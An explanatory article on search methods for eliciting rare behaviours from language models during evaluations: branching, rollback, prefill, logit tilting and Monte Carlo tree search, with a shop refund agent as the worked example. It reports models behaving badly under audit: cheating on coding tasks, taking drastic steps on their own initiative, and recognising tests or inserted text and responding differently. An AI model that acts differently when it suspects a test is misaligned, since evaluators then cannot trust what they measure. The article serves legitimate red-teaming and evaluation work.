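# Tree search for eliciting rare behaviours from language models in capability evaluations

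## Why ordinary sampling misses rare behaviours

A large language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far. The software usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even. At temperature zero, known as greedy decoding, the software always picks the most likely token. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* that deployed agents almost never use greedy decoding. The same prompt can therefore produce different outputs on different runs.

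Developers and outside evaluators test a model, called the target model, by running conversations with it and examining what happens. An auditor, either a person or another model, writes the scenario, the user's messages and often the tool results that the target model reads. A judge, either a program or a model, scores the finished transcript for the behaviour sought. In Petri, a widely used auditing tool described in *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026), one model plays the user and the environment across many scenarios, and a second model scores the transcripts.

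Our running example is a harmless one, a customer-service agent that an online shop runs on a language model. The agent can look up orders and issue refunds, but the shop allows refunds only within 30 days of delivery. The agent nearly always follows this rule but occasionally refunds an older order. To test it, the auditor plays the customers and a simulated order system supplies the delivery dates. The judge can be a few lines of code that compare each refund date with the delivery date.

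### Two senses of "rare"

Suppose the shop's records show one improper refund in every 10,000 conversations. Two different agents could produce that record. One has the same 1-in-10,000 chance of failing in every conversation, whatever the customer writes. The other fails only when the customer paid partly with a gift card from a discontinued series, in which case it always gets the date wrong. Only one customer in 10,000 has such a card.

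Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the quantity that separates the two agents. The elicitation probability of an input x is the share of sampled replies to x that show the behaviour. Write it p(x). The overall rate is then the average of p(x) over the inputs that users send:

p = Σ P(x) · p(x)

where P(x) is the probability that a user sends x. A small p can come from a small p(x) everywhere, or from a large p(x) on inputs with a tiny P(x), or from any mixture. Jones and colleagues observe that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the inputs with the largest elicitation probabilities.

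The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied a model at temperature zero, where the same input always produces the same output, so a behaviour can be rare only across inputs and repeating an input yields nothing new. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead sampled many replies to a fixed set of inputs. They gave 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no adversarial wording added, to five small open models that had been through safety training. With one greedy reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The corresponding figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%.

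The judge could also make mistakes across the 10,000 replies to each request. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would show an apparent hit even if the model never produced a harmful reply. But false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the Llama result. Olmo's hit rate of 17.9% implies at most about two false alarms per 100,000 replies, so the judge would have to err far more often on Llama's replies than on Olmo's.

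In a conversation of several turns, the two senses become harder to separate because the target model's earlier replies become part of its later input. Suppose the refund agent promises the customer in its second reply that it will look for an exception. That promise was an unlikely output at the start of the conversation, but by the fourth message it is part of an unusual input, and an improper refund may now be much more probable than it was at the start. Jao and Lampinen point out that many of the behaviours that matter for safety surface only in particular contexts, often several turns into an interaction.

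### The arithmetic of plain sampling

Plain sampling means running the target model n times under the conditions of interest and counting. If each run shows the behaviour with probability p, independently of the others, all n runs come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one occurrence is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

and the expected number of occurrences is n · p. For the refund agent p is 1 in 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has a chance of about 9.5% of containing a single improper refund, so nine such tests in ten would report a clean record. A million real customers would then receive about 100 improper refunds. The mismatch of scale is ordinary: according to Jones and colleagues, evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

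If a behaviour never occurs in n runs, the 95% upper bound on its rate p is roughly 3/n. The bound is the value of p at which the probability of seeing no occurrences, (1 − p)^n, equals 0.05. Solving gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Runs (n) | Expected occurrences at p = 1 in 10,000 | Chance of at least one | 95% upper bound if none occurs |
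|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 3 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | nearly 100% | 3 in 1,000,000 |

A test of 1,000 conversations with no improper refunds is compatible with a rate thirty times the true one, which would mean 3,000 improper refunds among a million customers. As the row for 10,000 runs shows, an expected count of one does not make an occurrence certain. Assuming that it does is a common mistake, which Angell and colleagues make in a footnote about a million daily queries with a one-in-a-million risk each. They equate the chance of at least one harmful output with the expected count, which is one, but the chance is about 63%. The two numbers are close only when n · p is well below one.

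The bound also depends on assumptions that evaluations often violate. One is that the runs are independent draws from the conditions that the claim is about. Running 1,000 customer scripts 1,000 times each gives a million conversations. For the agent with an even risk in every conversation, this test will almost certainly find improper refunds, about 100 of them. For the agent with the gift-card fault, the test can find one only if at least one of the 1,000 scripts mentions such a card, and the chance of that is again 9.5%. The 999,000 repetitions don't improve that chance, so the bound on the share of inputs that trigger the fault is 3/1,000, not 3/1,000,000. The bound also assumes that the judge catches every case. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

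Some behaviours are rare enough in real traffic that ordinary sampling can easily miss them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a model grade samples of ChatGPT traffic at OpenAI. For GPT-5.4, the rates across nine categories of disallowed content ranged from 3.7 per 100,000 assistant turns (self-harm) to 110.2 (sexual content). A sample of 1,000 turns from the same traffic would have about a 4% chance of containing at least one case of the rarest category, and about a 67% chance for the most common.

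An audit may overlook a single odd transcript, so discovering a new type of behaviour takes more than one occurrence. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new type of misbehaviour once it appeared ten times. They allowed for up to ten new types and accepted a 5% risk of missing any of them. With about 700,000 sampled turns, they could expect to detect behaviours with a rate of at least 2.86 per 100,000 turns. The plain 3/n rule would have given 0.43. They add that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. Here n · p is again 0.1, so the chance of seeing the failure is again 9.5%.

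More computing power helps, but a behaviour with probability p takes an average of 1/p runs to appear once, and measuring its rate well takes hundreds of occurrences. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) wanted about 500 examples of behaviours as rare as 1 in 100,000, enough to keep the relative standard error of the measured rate below 5%. They drew 50 million replies to each of 20 prompts, a billion in total. This was feasible because the model was very small (0.8 billion parameters), each reply stopped at 50 tokens, and they judged replies by matching text patterns. By contrast, a test conversation with the refund agent involves several turns, calls to the order system and an auditor that also costs money to run. Statistical methods can estimate much smaller probabilities than plain sampling can, down to one in a billion in the setting Parulekar and Liu (2026) study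 in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, but they rely on their own assumptions.

### Capability and propensity

The shop's owner might ask whether the agent can issue an improper refund at all, or how often it will do so with ordinary customers. The first question is about capability, meaning what a model can do under some conditions, and the second is about propensity, meaning how often it does it under stated conditions. The same distinction applies when the rare behaviour is a success. A model that solves a hard programming task once in 10,000 attempts has some ability to solve it, which is hard to see from its average score.

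OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) similarly distinguishes what a new model can do from how it is likely to behave in real use. Its method, which Williams and colleagues describe in full, estimates how the model will behave. It takes recent user conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Because the conversations are a representative sample, the share of bad replies estimates the share that users will see. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and leaves those to adversarial testing and other targeted work.

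For the capability question, a single transcript in which the behaviour occurs can be enough. An auditor looking for one may choose unusual customers, repeat the conversations that seem promising and abandon the rest. These choices make the sample useless for measuring frequency. If 500 steered conversations produce 12 improper refunds, the figure of 12 in 500 reflects the auditor's efforts and does not measure how often the shop's customers would receive one. But each of the 12 transcripts still shows that the agent issued an improper refund in that conversation, under those conditions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about automated red-teaming, the deliberate hunt for failures, which finds where and how a model fails but does not give the probability of the failure.

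Finding nothing in a search is weaker evidence that a behaviour is rare than finding nothing in a random sample. The 3/n bound does not apply to a search because its runs are not independent draws from the traffic in question, and the evaluator may have looked in the wrong places.

Unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens altogether, a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so in the strictest sense it can produce anything. A capability claim therefore needs a minimum probability. Lin and colleagues count a possible course of a conversation only if its probability, under the deployed sampling settings, is at least a chosen fraction of the probability of a typical course of the same length. An example that meets this threshold shows that the system as deployed could realistically produce the behaviour. More broadly, they argue that current practice confuses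 what an agent happened to produce on one run with what it could produce, and that agent safety should therefore be measured by search.

### Searching instead of sampling

Search draws further samples from points where earlier ones looked likely to lead to the behaviour. Suppose the refund agent promises to look for an exception in one conversation out of 100, that improper refunds happen only after such a promise, and that one promise in 100 leads to one. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000, so plain sampling needs 10,000 complete conversations on average to produce an improper refund. An auditor who can save and resume conversations needs about 100 openings to find one with a promise and, if that opening is typical, about 100 fresh continuations from the saved point to get an improper refund. The total is about 200 partial conversations, because the auditor can look for the two unlikely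 steps one after the other instead of waiting for both to happen in the same run.

The saving depends on being able to measure progress towards the behaviour, which may not be possible. Xun and colleagues argue that most behaviours of interest are binary in practice: an agent either tries to break into a website or does not, and the failed attempts give no indication of which came closer. A score that rises before the behaviour appears has to be designed separately for each behaviour. The shop's date-checking code does not provide such a score, because it returns zero for every conversation until the refund goes through. To guide a search, the auditor would need a second score, perhaps a model's rating of how far the agent has moved towards making an exception. If that rating depends more on a sympathetic tone than on the chance of a refund, the search will concentrate its samples on friendly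 conversations in which the agent never breaks the rule.

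## Resetting, branching and rewriting a model's context

An auditor that can save and resume conversations must decide at every turn which one to continue and what to write next. Jao and Lampinen treat this as a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions with chance outcomes. The state is the prefix, meaning everything in the target model's context so far. The action is the auditor's next turn, and the transition is the target model's sampled reply. The reward is the judge's score for the new state, from 0 to 1.

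In the refund test, a prefix might consist of the shop's instructions, a customer's complaint and the agent's first answer. The auditor writes the next message, the agent replies, and the judge returns 1 if an improper refund has gone through and 0 otherwise. Each prefix is a node in a tree of possible conversations. At a choice point in this tree, the auditor decides what comes next. At a chance point, the target model samples a reply, which the auditor can't choose. A tool result comes at a choice point if the auditor simulates the order system and so chooses the delivery date, and at a chance point if a real order system supplies it.

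The value of a prefix is the score that the auditor can expect to reach from it, which depends on how the auditor will continue. Jao and Lampinen use two versions, known in reinforcement learning as the Bellman equations:

V^π(s) = r(s) + γ · E[V^π(s′)], averaging over the auditor's usual turns and the target model's replies

V*(s) = r(s) + γ · max over u of E[V*(s′)], averaging over the target model's replies only

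Here r(s) is the judge's score at prefix s, u is the auditor's next turn, and s′ is the prefix after that turn and the reply to it. The symbol π stands for the probability that the auditor writes each possible turn. The discount γ, which Jao and Lampinen set at 0.9, gives later scores less weight.

Suppose the agent with the gift-card fault is dealing with an order older than 30 days, and one turn is left. If the auditor normally mentions one of the discontinued cards once in 1,000 tries, the prefix has a value of 0.9 × 1/1,000 = 0.0009. With the best possible turn, its value is 0.9. Searching over the auditor's turns is meant to find one that brings the value closer to 0.9.

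The maximum in the second equation covers only the auditor's turns. The auditor cannot make the agent promise an exception, but it can resample the agent's reply until a promise appears, which a customer in a single conversation cannot do. Resampling turns a chance point into something close to a choice point, but it takes about 100 draws. The auditor has to record the number of draws so that others can later work out how often the promise occurs.

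### Three ways to go back

A reset starts the conversation again from an empty context, so the model's replies follow the same distribution as with any customer who writes like the auditor. If the auditor doesn't adapt its messages to earlier runs, the share of resets that end in an improper refund estimates the rate among such customers, and the calculations for plain sampling apply.

A branch samples anew from a saved prefix. If the prefix is unchanged, the target model's next reply comes from the same distribution as at that point in the original conversation. The reply is on-policy, meaning the target model produced it under its normal sampling. By sampling many branches from an opening that contains a promise, an auditor can estimate the rate of improper refunds after that promise. Multiplying this rate by the probability of a promise estimates the overall rate, provided that the saved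 opening is typical of those with a promise. If the auditor collected ten promises and kept the most accommodating one, the measured rate applies to promises like that one, which are rarer than promises in general.

A rewrite changes text within the prefix before sampling. If the auditor replaces the customer's latest message, the reply is still what the agent would give to a customer who wrote the new one. How informative the reply is about normal use depends on how many customers would write that message. If the auditor changes an earlier message and keeps the agent's later replies, the prefix can contain replies that the agent would rarely give after the edit. For example, a customer might blame a postal strike for a late return, and the agent might promise to look for an exception. If the auditor deletes the mention of the strike, the agent's promise stays in the prefix, even though the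 agent would make it much more rarely to a customer without an excuse. The auditor can avoid this problem by cutting everything after the edited message and sampling again.

The same applies to editing tool results. The auditor might change a delivery date from 12 days ago to 45 days ago. If the agent has not yet replied to the lookup, its reply shows how it treats a 45-day-old order, and the shop does have orders that old. But if the agent has already told the customer that the order qualifies, the edit turns a correct statement into a mistake that the agent did not make. A refund then shows that the agent fails to correct a mistake in its context, not that it misreads dates.

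The auditor can also write part of the target model's turn, which is called a prefill. Inserting the promise this way avoids having to sample replies until one contains it. The software still samples the rest of the reply from the target model, but the inserted text is off-policy because the target model didn't generate it. The result therefore shows how often the agent issues an improper refund once the promise is in its turn, but not how often the agent would write the promise. An evaluator with access to token probabilities can compute how likely the target model was to write a prefill and discard those it would practically never produce.

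| Operation | Where the next reply comes from | What the result shows about normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | The target model's normal distribution from the start | The rate among users who write like the auditor |
| Branch | The normal distribution after the saved prefix | The rate after that prefix; the overall rate also needs the chance of reaching it |
| Rewrite of the latest user turn or tool result | The normal distribution after the new text | The response to that situation, if it occurs in use |
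| Rewrite of earlier text, keeping later replies | The distribution after replies to something else | The response to a history that may be very unlikely |
| Prefill | The distribution after words the target model did not write | The response once those words are there |

Some methods involve prefilling even though they aren't called that. In OpenAI's simulated deployment, a new model replaces only the last reply in a recorded conversation, so in long conversations it continues from the old model's earlier replies, which it might not have written itself.

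### Restoring more than the text

A Markov decision process requires a state that contains everything that affects what happens next. For a chat model without tools, the text in the context is enough. An agent's state also includes whatever its tools can read or change. Suppose the first branch from a saved prefix ends in a refund and the order system marks the order as refunded. If the auditor restores only the text, the agent finds nothing left to refund in any later branch. Fifty branches can then contain at most one improper refund, so the behaviour looks rarer than it is.

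The opposite error can occur when time passes between saving a conversation and resuming it. An auditor saves a conversation after the agent has looked up an order delivered 29 days ago, then resumes it two days later. The agent relies on the lookup in its context and issues the refund. The judge's code calculates 31 days from the delivery date to today's date and reports an improper refund, although the agent followed the rule on the information it had.

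Hidden reasoning is harder to restore. Many models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the developer may not show it to outside evaluators. If the agent had worked out in its reasoning that an order was too old, the model has to work this out again in a branch restored from the visible messages alone, and it may reach a different answer. Some closed models also don't accept inserted reasoning. For these, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, put the text between visible thinking tags in the reply, and they note that this is not equivalent to the model's native reasoning.

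An evaluator can restore an environment before each new continuation from a snapshot, a saved copy of its state. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, treats a branch point in its StateFork project as a slice of the entire system, including databases, files, the memory of running processes, configurations and caches. Checkpoints in Inspect, the evaluation framework of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, save only the agent's messages, selected directories and the record of the test run. They omit process memory, tools that are still running and effects outside the test environment. Such a checkpoint can be enough to resume a crashed test, but branches of a search could differ in anything it leaves out.

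The alternative is replay, which rebuilds the state by repeating the earlier steps. Replay needs less storage than a full copy, but it takes longer for deeper branch points and works only if the same steps always lead to the same state. If the replay carries out the actions again, a customer who received a refund in the original conversation receives a second one. If it only returns the recorded results, no money moves, but the order system has no record of the refund. Similarly, an agent whose context shows that it opened a support ticket gets an error when it looks the ticket up.

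Neither method can reset an outside service. A payment provider still has its record of a refund after the shop has restored its own database, and it may reject the next refund as a duplicate or block the account after many attempts. *Agent Control via Time‑Travel Checkpoints*, a practitioner's note, recommends compensating actions for such cases, and refusing to go back where an action has no safe reversal. But cancelling a refund adds a second entry to the ledger, and an agent that reads the ledger will see both. Searches that run in a real web environment, like the one in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2025), have the same problem with any site that stores what a visitor did. A simulated payment provider would solve the shop's problem, but the agent might behave differently if the simulation is unconvincing.

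### Rollback in Petri

Petri, an open-source tool introduced in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), avoids most of these difficulties because its standard environment is text. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration between Meridian Labs and UK AISI's red team. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The auditor sets up the target model's instructions, a first user message and any tools the scenario needs. It invents the tools and writes their results, so no real code runs. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, a rollback returns the target model to an earlier checkpoint with no record of the abandoned branch, while the auditor keeps everything it has seen.

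After a rollback, the target model samples its reply from the restored prefix as usual, but the auditor uses the earlier failures to write its next message. In the refund test, an auditor that has seen the agent turn down three appeals can write a fourth that avoids whatever the agent objected to. The last branch may then read as if the customer succeeded on the first attempt, although it took four. Petri's judge can take this into account because it reads all the branches on one timeline with the branch points marked.

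Petri rolls back a conversation by replaying part of it. Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri.target* explains that every message the auditor sends receives an identifier, which the auditor uses to return to that message. Petri creates a new branch, feeds it the recorded steps up to that point and then switches to live sampling. If the order of the program's calls no longer matches the recording, Petri raises an error. When caching is on, Petri stores replies separately for sibling branches. With a shared cache, two branches with identical text would receive the same stored reply, so a hundred samples could all be copies of one reply.

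Petri's auditor decides when to roll back, and early auditor models seldom did. When the target model refused, these models repeated the request or pressed harder, which Anthropic says usually produced more refusals. Anthropic changed the auditor's instructions to encourage earlier rollbacks. Jao and Lampinen classify the resulting method as depth-first search, which follows one branch until it looks hopeless and then backs up. They compare it with a search that keeps several branches open. The auditor can also prefill the target model's reply, but that option is off by default.

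Simulated tools are a weaker substitute for evaluating a coding agent that people use inside a particular product. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* therefore runs the model inside products such as Claude Code, with their real instructions and tool definitions, though the auditor still supplies most of the tool results. These products insert the date, working directory and operating system into the conversation, which might contradict the auditor's scenario. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that the auditor rewrites these details before the target model reads them. Petri Dish has no prefill tool.

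### Changing how the target model samples

Branching repeats the target model's normal sampling until an unusual reply appears. An evaluator can also change the sampling itself so that such a reply appears sooner. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) builds such a method on Bloom, an open-source tool that turns a short description of a behaviour into an evaluation. In Bloom's four stages, an auditor model works out what the behaviour involves, writes scenarios in which it might occur, holds a conversation with the target model in each scenario, and scores the transcripts from 0 to 10.

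WILT changes only the conversation stage. It runs several rounds per scenario, and in each round the auditor revises its strategy in light of earlier transcripts and their scores. This part of the method is called G-PAIR. The other part, LogitTilt, changes how the software picks each token of the target model's reply:

score(token) = log p(token | conversation) + β · log p(token | conversation, eliciting prompt)

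Both probabilities come from the target model. For the second, the software adds instructions to show the behaviour and a short prefill that begins it. The software then converts the combined scores back into probabilities and draws the next token from them. When β is zero, this is ordinary sampling. As β rises, tokens that fit the behaviour gain weight, but a token still needs a reasonable probability in the ordinary conversation to be chosen often.

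Suppose the refund agent is about to write either "cannot" or "can", with ordinary probabilities of 99% and 1%. Under an eliciting prompt, the probabilities are 10% and 90%. The chance of "can" rises to about 8% with β = 1, 45% with β = 2, and 88% with β = 3. WILT also removes any token whose ordinary probability is below a floor, so a floor of 2% would rule out "can" at any β.

Skapars and Manino tested four small open models, each with roughly 3 to 4.5 billion parameters, on eight behaviours. Each test used 100 three-turn scenarios. The table gives their results for encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B. The second column is the judge's average score as a percentage of the maximum. The third is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the unmodified model assigns to the tokens in its reply.

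| Method | Behaviour score | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom, one conversation per scenario | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| Bloom, best of several conversations | 51.0% | 27.5% |
| G-PAIR only | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| LogitTilt only | 99.5% | 37.1% |
| WILT (both) | 100.0% | 40.0% |

All the methods except the single conversation had the same computing budget. WILT scored higher than the best of several ordinary conversations in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. On three behaviours, Qwen3.5-4B looked more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B under ordinary Bloom, but the difference disappeared under WILT. The same judge chose the best round and gave the final score, so some of the gain could come from the judge's mistakes. But when Skapars and Manino had a different model re-evaluate the transcripts, LogitTilt and WILT remained about 40 points ahead of the other methods.

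The trade-off between plausibility and elicitation varied by model. On Qwen3.5-4B, steering the output raised the behaviour score with no loss of token probability. On Gemma-4-E4B, most of the gain came with a drop in token probability of up to three percentage points. No method raised Gemma's self-harm score above 50%, possibly because the model sometimes refused even under the eliciting prompt, which limited what LogitTilt could elicit.

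A reply with a high average token probability looks ordinary token by token, but the behaviour it shows may still be rare. Adding the two logarithms favours tokens that were already likely, which by itself raises the average. At 37% per token, a particular 200-token reply has a probability of about 1 in 10^86. Almost any specific reply of that length is extremely improbable, and the frequency of a behaviour is the total probability of all the replies that show it.

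Skapars and Manino also counted how many ordinary replies it took for the best one to match the score of a single tilted reply. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, the number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. Ordinary sampling matched the score every time, so the unmodified models could also produce replies that scored this high. The initial score gap predicted the number of replies poorly. For Qwen3.5-4B, the gap was 48 points for political bias and 44 for self-harm encouragement, but matching the tilted reply took 63 replies for political bias and 898 for self-harm encouragement.

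### When models recognise edits and tests

A prefilled promise is a good substitute for one the agent wrote itself if the agent continues both in the same way. If the inserted words are exactly those the agent once wrote after the same messages, and nothing else is missing from the state, the two contexts are identical and so are the distributions over continuations. Usually, though, the auditor writes the words, and there is now considerable evidence that models respond differently to words they didn't write.

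G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, which is how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Five chat models each showed lower entropy when reading their own replies than when reading replies by the other four. The effect was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and clearest at about 70 billion. Llama-3.1-70B's entropy also rose when a prefill committed it to a topic it had not been about to choose, such as haggis after a request to think of a food. G. and Lindsey conclude that behaviour after a prefill differs from natural behaviour, which complicates the use of prefills in evaluations. Their models were well behind the frontier and their prompts were simple. Higher entropy also has no fixed effect on behaviour, so it could make an improper refund either more or less likely.

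Wang and colleagues tested whether newer models notice text inserted into their context. They generated 1,527 trivial either-or questions and, for each model, kept only those it answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other answer into the model's reasoning, the start of its reply or an earlier turn. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions as foreign, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged untouched text. With the strongest prompting, it identified 95% of the inserted reasoning.

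The model could also return to its usual answer, which Wang and colleagues call resistance. Opus 4.5 did so in 48.6% of the cases with inserted reasoning, and in about half of those it did not identify the text as foreign. Style mainly affected detection, while resistance depended on whether the insertion went against the model's preference. A promise of an exception goes against the refund agent's usual practice, so the agent may return to the 30-day rule even if the inserted promise matches its style perfectly. The test would then understate how often a natural promise leads to a refund.

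The evidence from longer tasks is less clear. When Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 transcripts in which the assistant had already behaved badly, it denied writing the inserted turns in 88% of cases. They could not measure false alarms because they had no transcripts of the model's own misconduct for comparison. False alarms may matter, since the later Opus 4.6 denied writing even most of its own successful work on programming tasks. Some recognition came from hidden formatting tags that reloading saved messages had left in another model's text. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and its answers changed when the researchers removed them. Models that were simply told to continue an edited conversation almost never remarked on the edit, so an auditor cannot rule out an effect just because such remarks are absent.

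Models can also recognise that the whole conversation is a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models examined, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often said it was being tested.

Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more often and scored as safer. In an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem, altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht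 and colleagues found that mentioning a test had little effect on behaviour. It also cites work by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently.

Rewritten contexts can be defended on the grounds that the target model sees only its current context. If a real customer could have sent the rewritten message, and the shop's system could have returned the rewritten date, then the agent's reply shows what it would do in that situation, regardless of who set it up. This argument is strong for user messages and tool results but weaker for a prefill, because the agent would also have to be reasonably likely to write the inserted words itself.

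Two experiments with Petri give the reply some support. *Petri 2.0* (Anthropic, 2026) revised the scenarios and added a classifier that flags implausible text for the auditor to rewrite before the target model reads it. Together, these changes cut signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, while rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most of the models tested. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Its measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the rate at which models cheated on the task did not change significantly.

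If the artificial look of the earlier tests had caused the results, the rates should have moved more. But many transcripts still looked artificial after the changes, so the models may have reacted to the remaining cues. Realism can also affect results in other ways. In Petri 2.0, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. After examining the transcripts, Anthropic gave as a likely reason that the more realistic scenarios made opportunities for misconduct harder to spot, and some models missed them.

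## How Monte Carlo tree search works on conversations

In Petri, the auditor model chooses when to abandon a conversation and which earlier point to return to. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses a formula instead. For every saved prefix, the search program records how often it has continued from there and the average score of those continuations. It puts these two numbers into the formula to select where to sample next.

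Monte Carlo tree search comes from computer Go. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) described Crazy Stone, a program for the small 9×9 board. Programmers had struggled to write a formula for evaluating unfinished Go positions, so Crazy Stone played random games to the end and averaged the results, playing more games from the moves that looked best. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced the selection rule that many later versions use or modify.

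Baier points out in *Research Summary* that MCTS only needs a way to sample what happens next and does not require the probabilities. An evaluator can therefore run it on a closed model that returns only text, as long as the model's interface accepts a saved conversation.

### The four steps

MCTS repeats the same loop until the budget runs out. Suppose the judge in the refund test is a model that rates each finished conversation from 0 to 1 by how close it came to an improper refund.

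**Selection** starts at the root, which holds the shop's instructions and the customer's first message. The program uses the selection rule to pick one of the auditor's possible next turns, moves to the resulting prefix and picks again. It stops when it reaches a prefix with an available turn it hasn't tried.

**Expansion** adds a node to the tree. The auditor sends an untried message, the agent replies, and the program saves the longer prefix.

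**Simulation** continues the conversation from the new prefix to its end. The auditor writes its remaining turns as usual, without consulting the tree, and the judge scores the result. Some later systems skip this step and estimate the score from the unfinished conversation. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, similarly uses a neural network to estimate the outcome of an unfinished game.

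**Backup** passes the score to every prefix on the path from the new node to the root. Each count n goes up by one, and each mean Q moves towards the new score:

Q ← Q + (score − Q) / n

Coulom found that this mean understates the value of a position and that a maximum overstates it, so the choice of backup rule matters.

After the last loop, a Go program plays a move, often the one with the most visits. An evaluator looking for a witness instead uses the transcripts collected during the search, and one improper refund counts wherever in the tree it occurred.

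### UCT and PUCT

Kocsis and Szepesvári treat the choice at each node as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines with too few plays to judge. Their rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), picks the turn a with the largest value of

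Q(a) + c · √(ln N / n(a))

Here Q(a) is the mean score of the continuations that went through turn a, n(a) is the number of those continuations, N is the total for all turns at this prefix, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, the exploration bonus. The bonus shrinks as more continuations go through a turn and grows slowly as continuations go through other turns, so the program never abandons a turn permanently. An untried turn has an infinite bonus, so the program tries it first.

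Suppose the auditor has three possible messages at some point: a complaint about the delivery, a question about the returns policy and a thank-you note. These messages have 6, 4 and 2 visits, so N is 12 and ln N is about 2.485.

| Auditor's turn | Visits | Mean score | Bonus, c = 0.5 | Total, c = 0.5 | Total, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 6 | 0.20 | 0.322 | 0.522 | 0.329 |
| Question | 4 | 0.10 | 0.394 | 0.494 | 0.258 |
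| Thank-you note | 2 | 0.00 | 0.557 | 0.557 | 0.223 |

With c = 0.5, the rule picks the thank-you note, which has the lowest mean score but the fewest visits. With c = 0.2, it picks the complaint. If c is 0.5 and the thank-you conversation scores 0.6, the note's mean rises to 0.20 over three visits, its total becomes 0.662, and it gets the next visit. If the conversation scores zero, the note's total falls to 0.462 and the next visit goes to the complaint.

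The right value of c depends on the size of the scores. If every mean in the table were a tenth as large, the program would select the thank-you note at both values of c, and it would select the complaint only if c were below about 0.042. When nearly all scores are close to zero, the bonus from an ordinary constant far outweighs the means, and the program spreads its visits almost evenly regardless of the judge's scores. The standard bandit rule for scores between 0 and 1 uses c = √2, or about 1.41, which is larger still.

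A very small constant causes the opposite problem. Suppose the shop's date-checking code supplies the scores. One of the complaint's six conversations ended in an improper refund, and the other two messages have produced none. With c = 0.05, the complaint would get the next 17 visits even if all of them scored zero, whereas with c = 0.5 the next visit would go to the thank-you note. The evaluator therefore has to match c to the spread of the scores, which is hard to know before the search has found anything.

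AlphaGo and its successors use a variant called PUCT, which adds a prior P(a), the probability that a model gives to turn a before the search has tried it. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, give the rule as

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

With c = 0.5 and equal priors, the complaint has the highest score at 0.282, followed by the question at 0.215 and the thank-you note at 0.192. If the prior is 80% for the thank-you note and 10% for each of the other two, the note has the highest score at 0.462.

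A prior saves visits when it favours useful messages, but it can delay the unusual message that an evaluator needs. While every score is zero, PUCT divides visits roughly in proportion to the priors. In the example of the agent with the gift-card fault, the auditor might mention such a card once in 1,000 tries. If the prior matches that rate, the program will visit the prefix about 1,000 times before it first tries the gift-card message. UCT would try the message as soon as it became a candidate.

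### What differs from a board game

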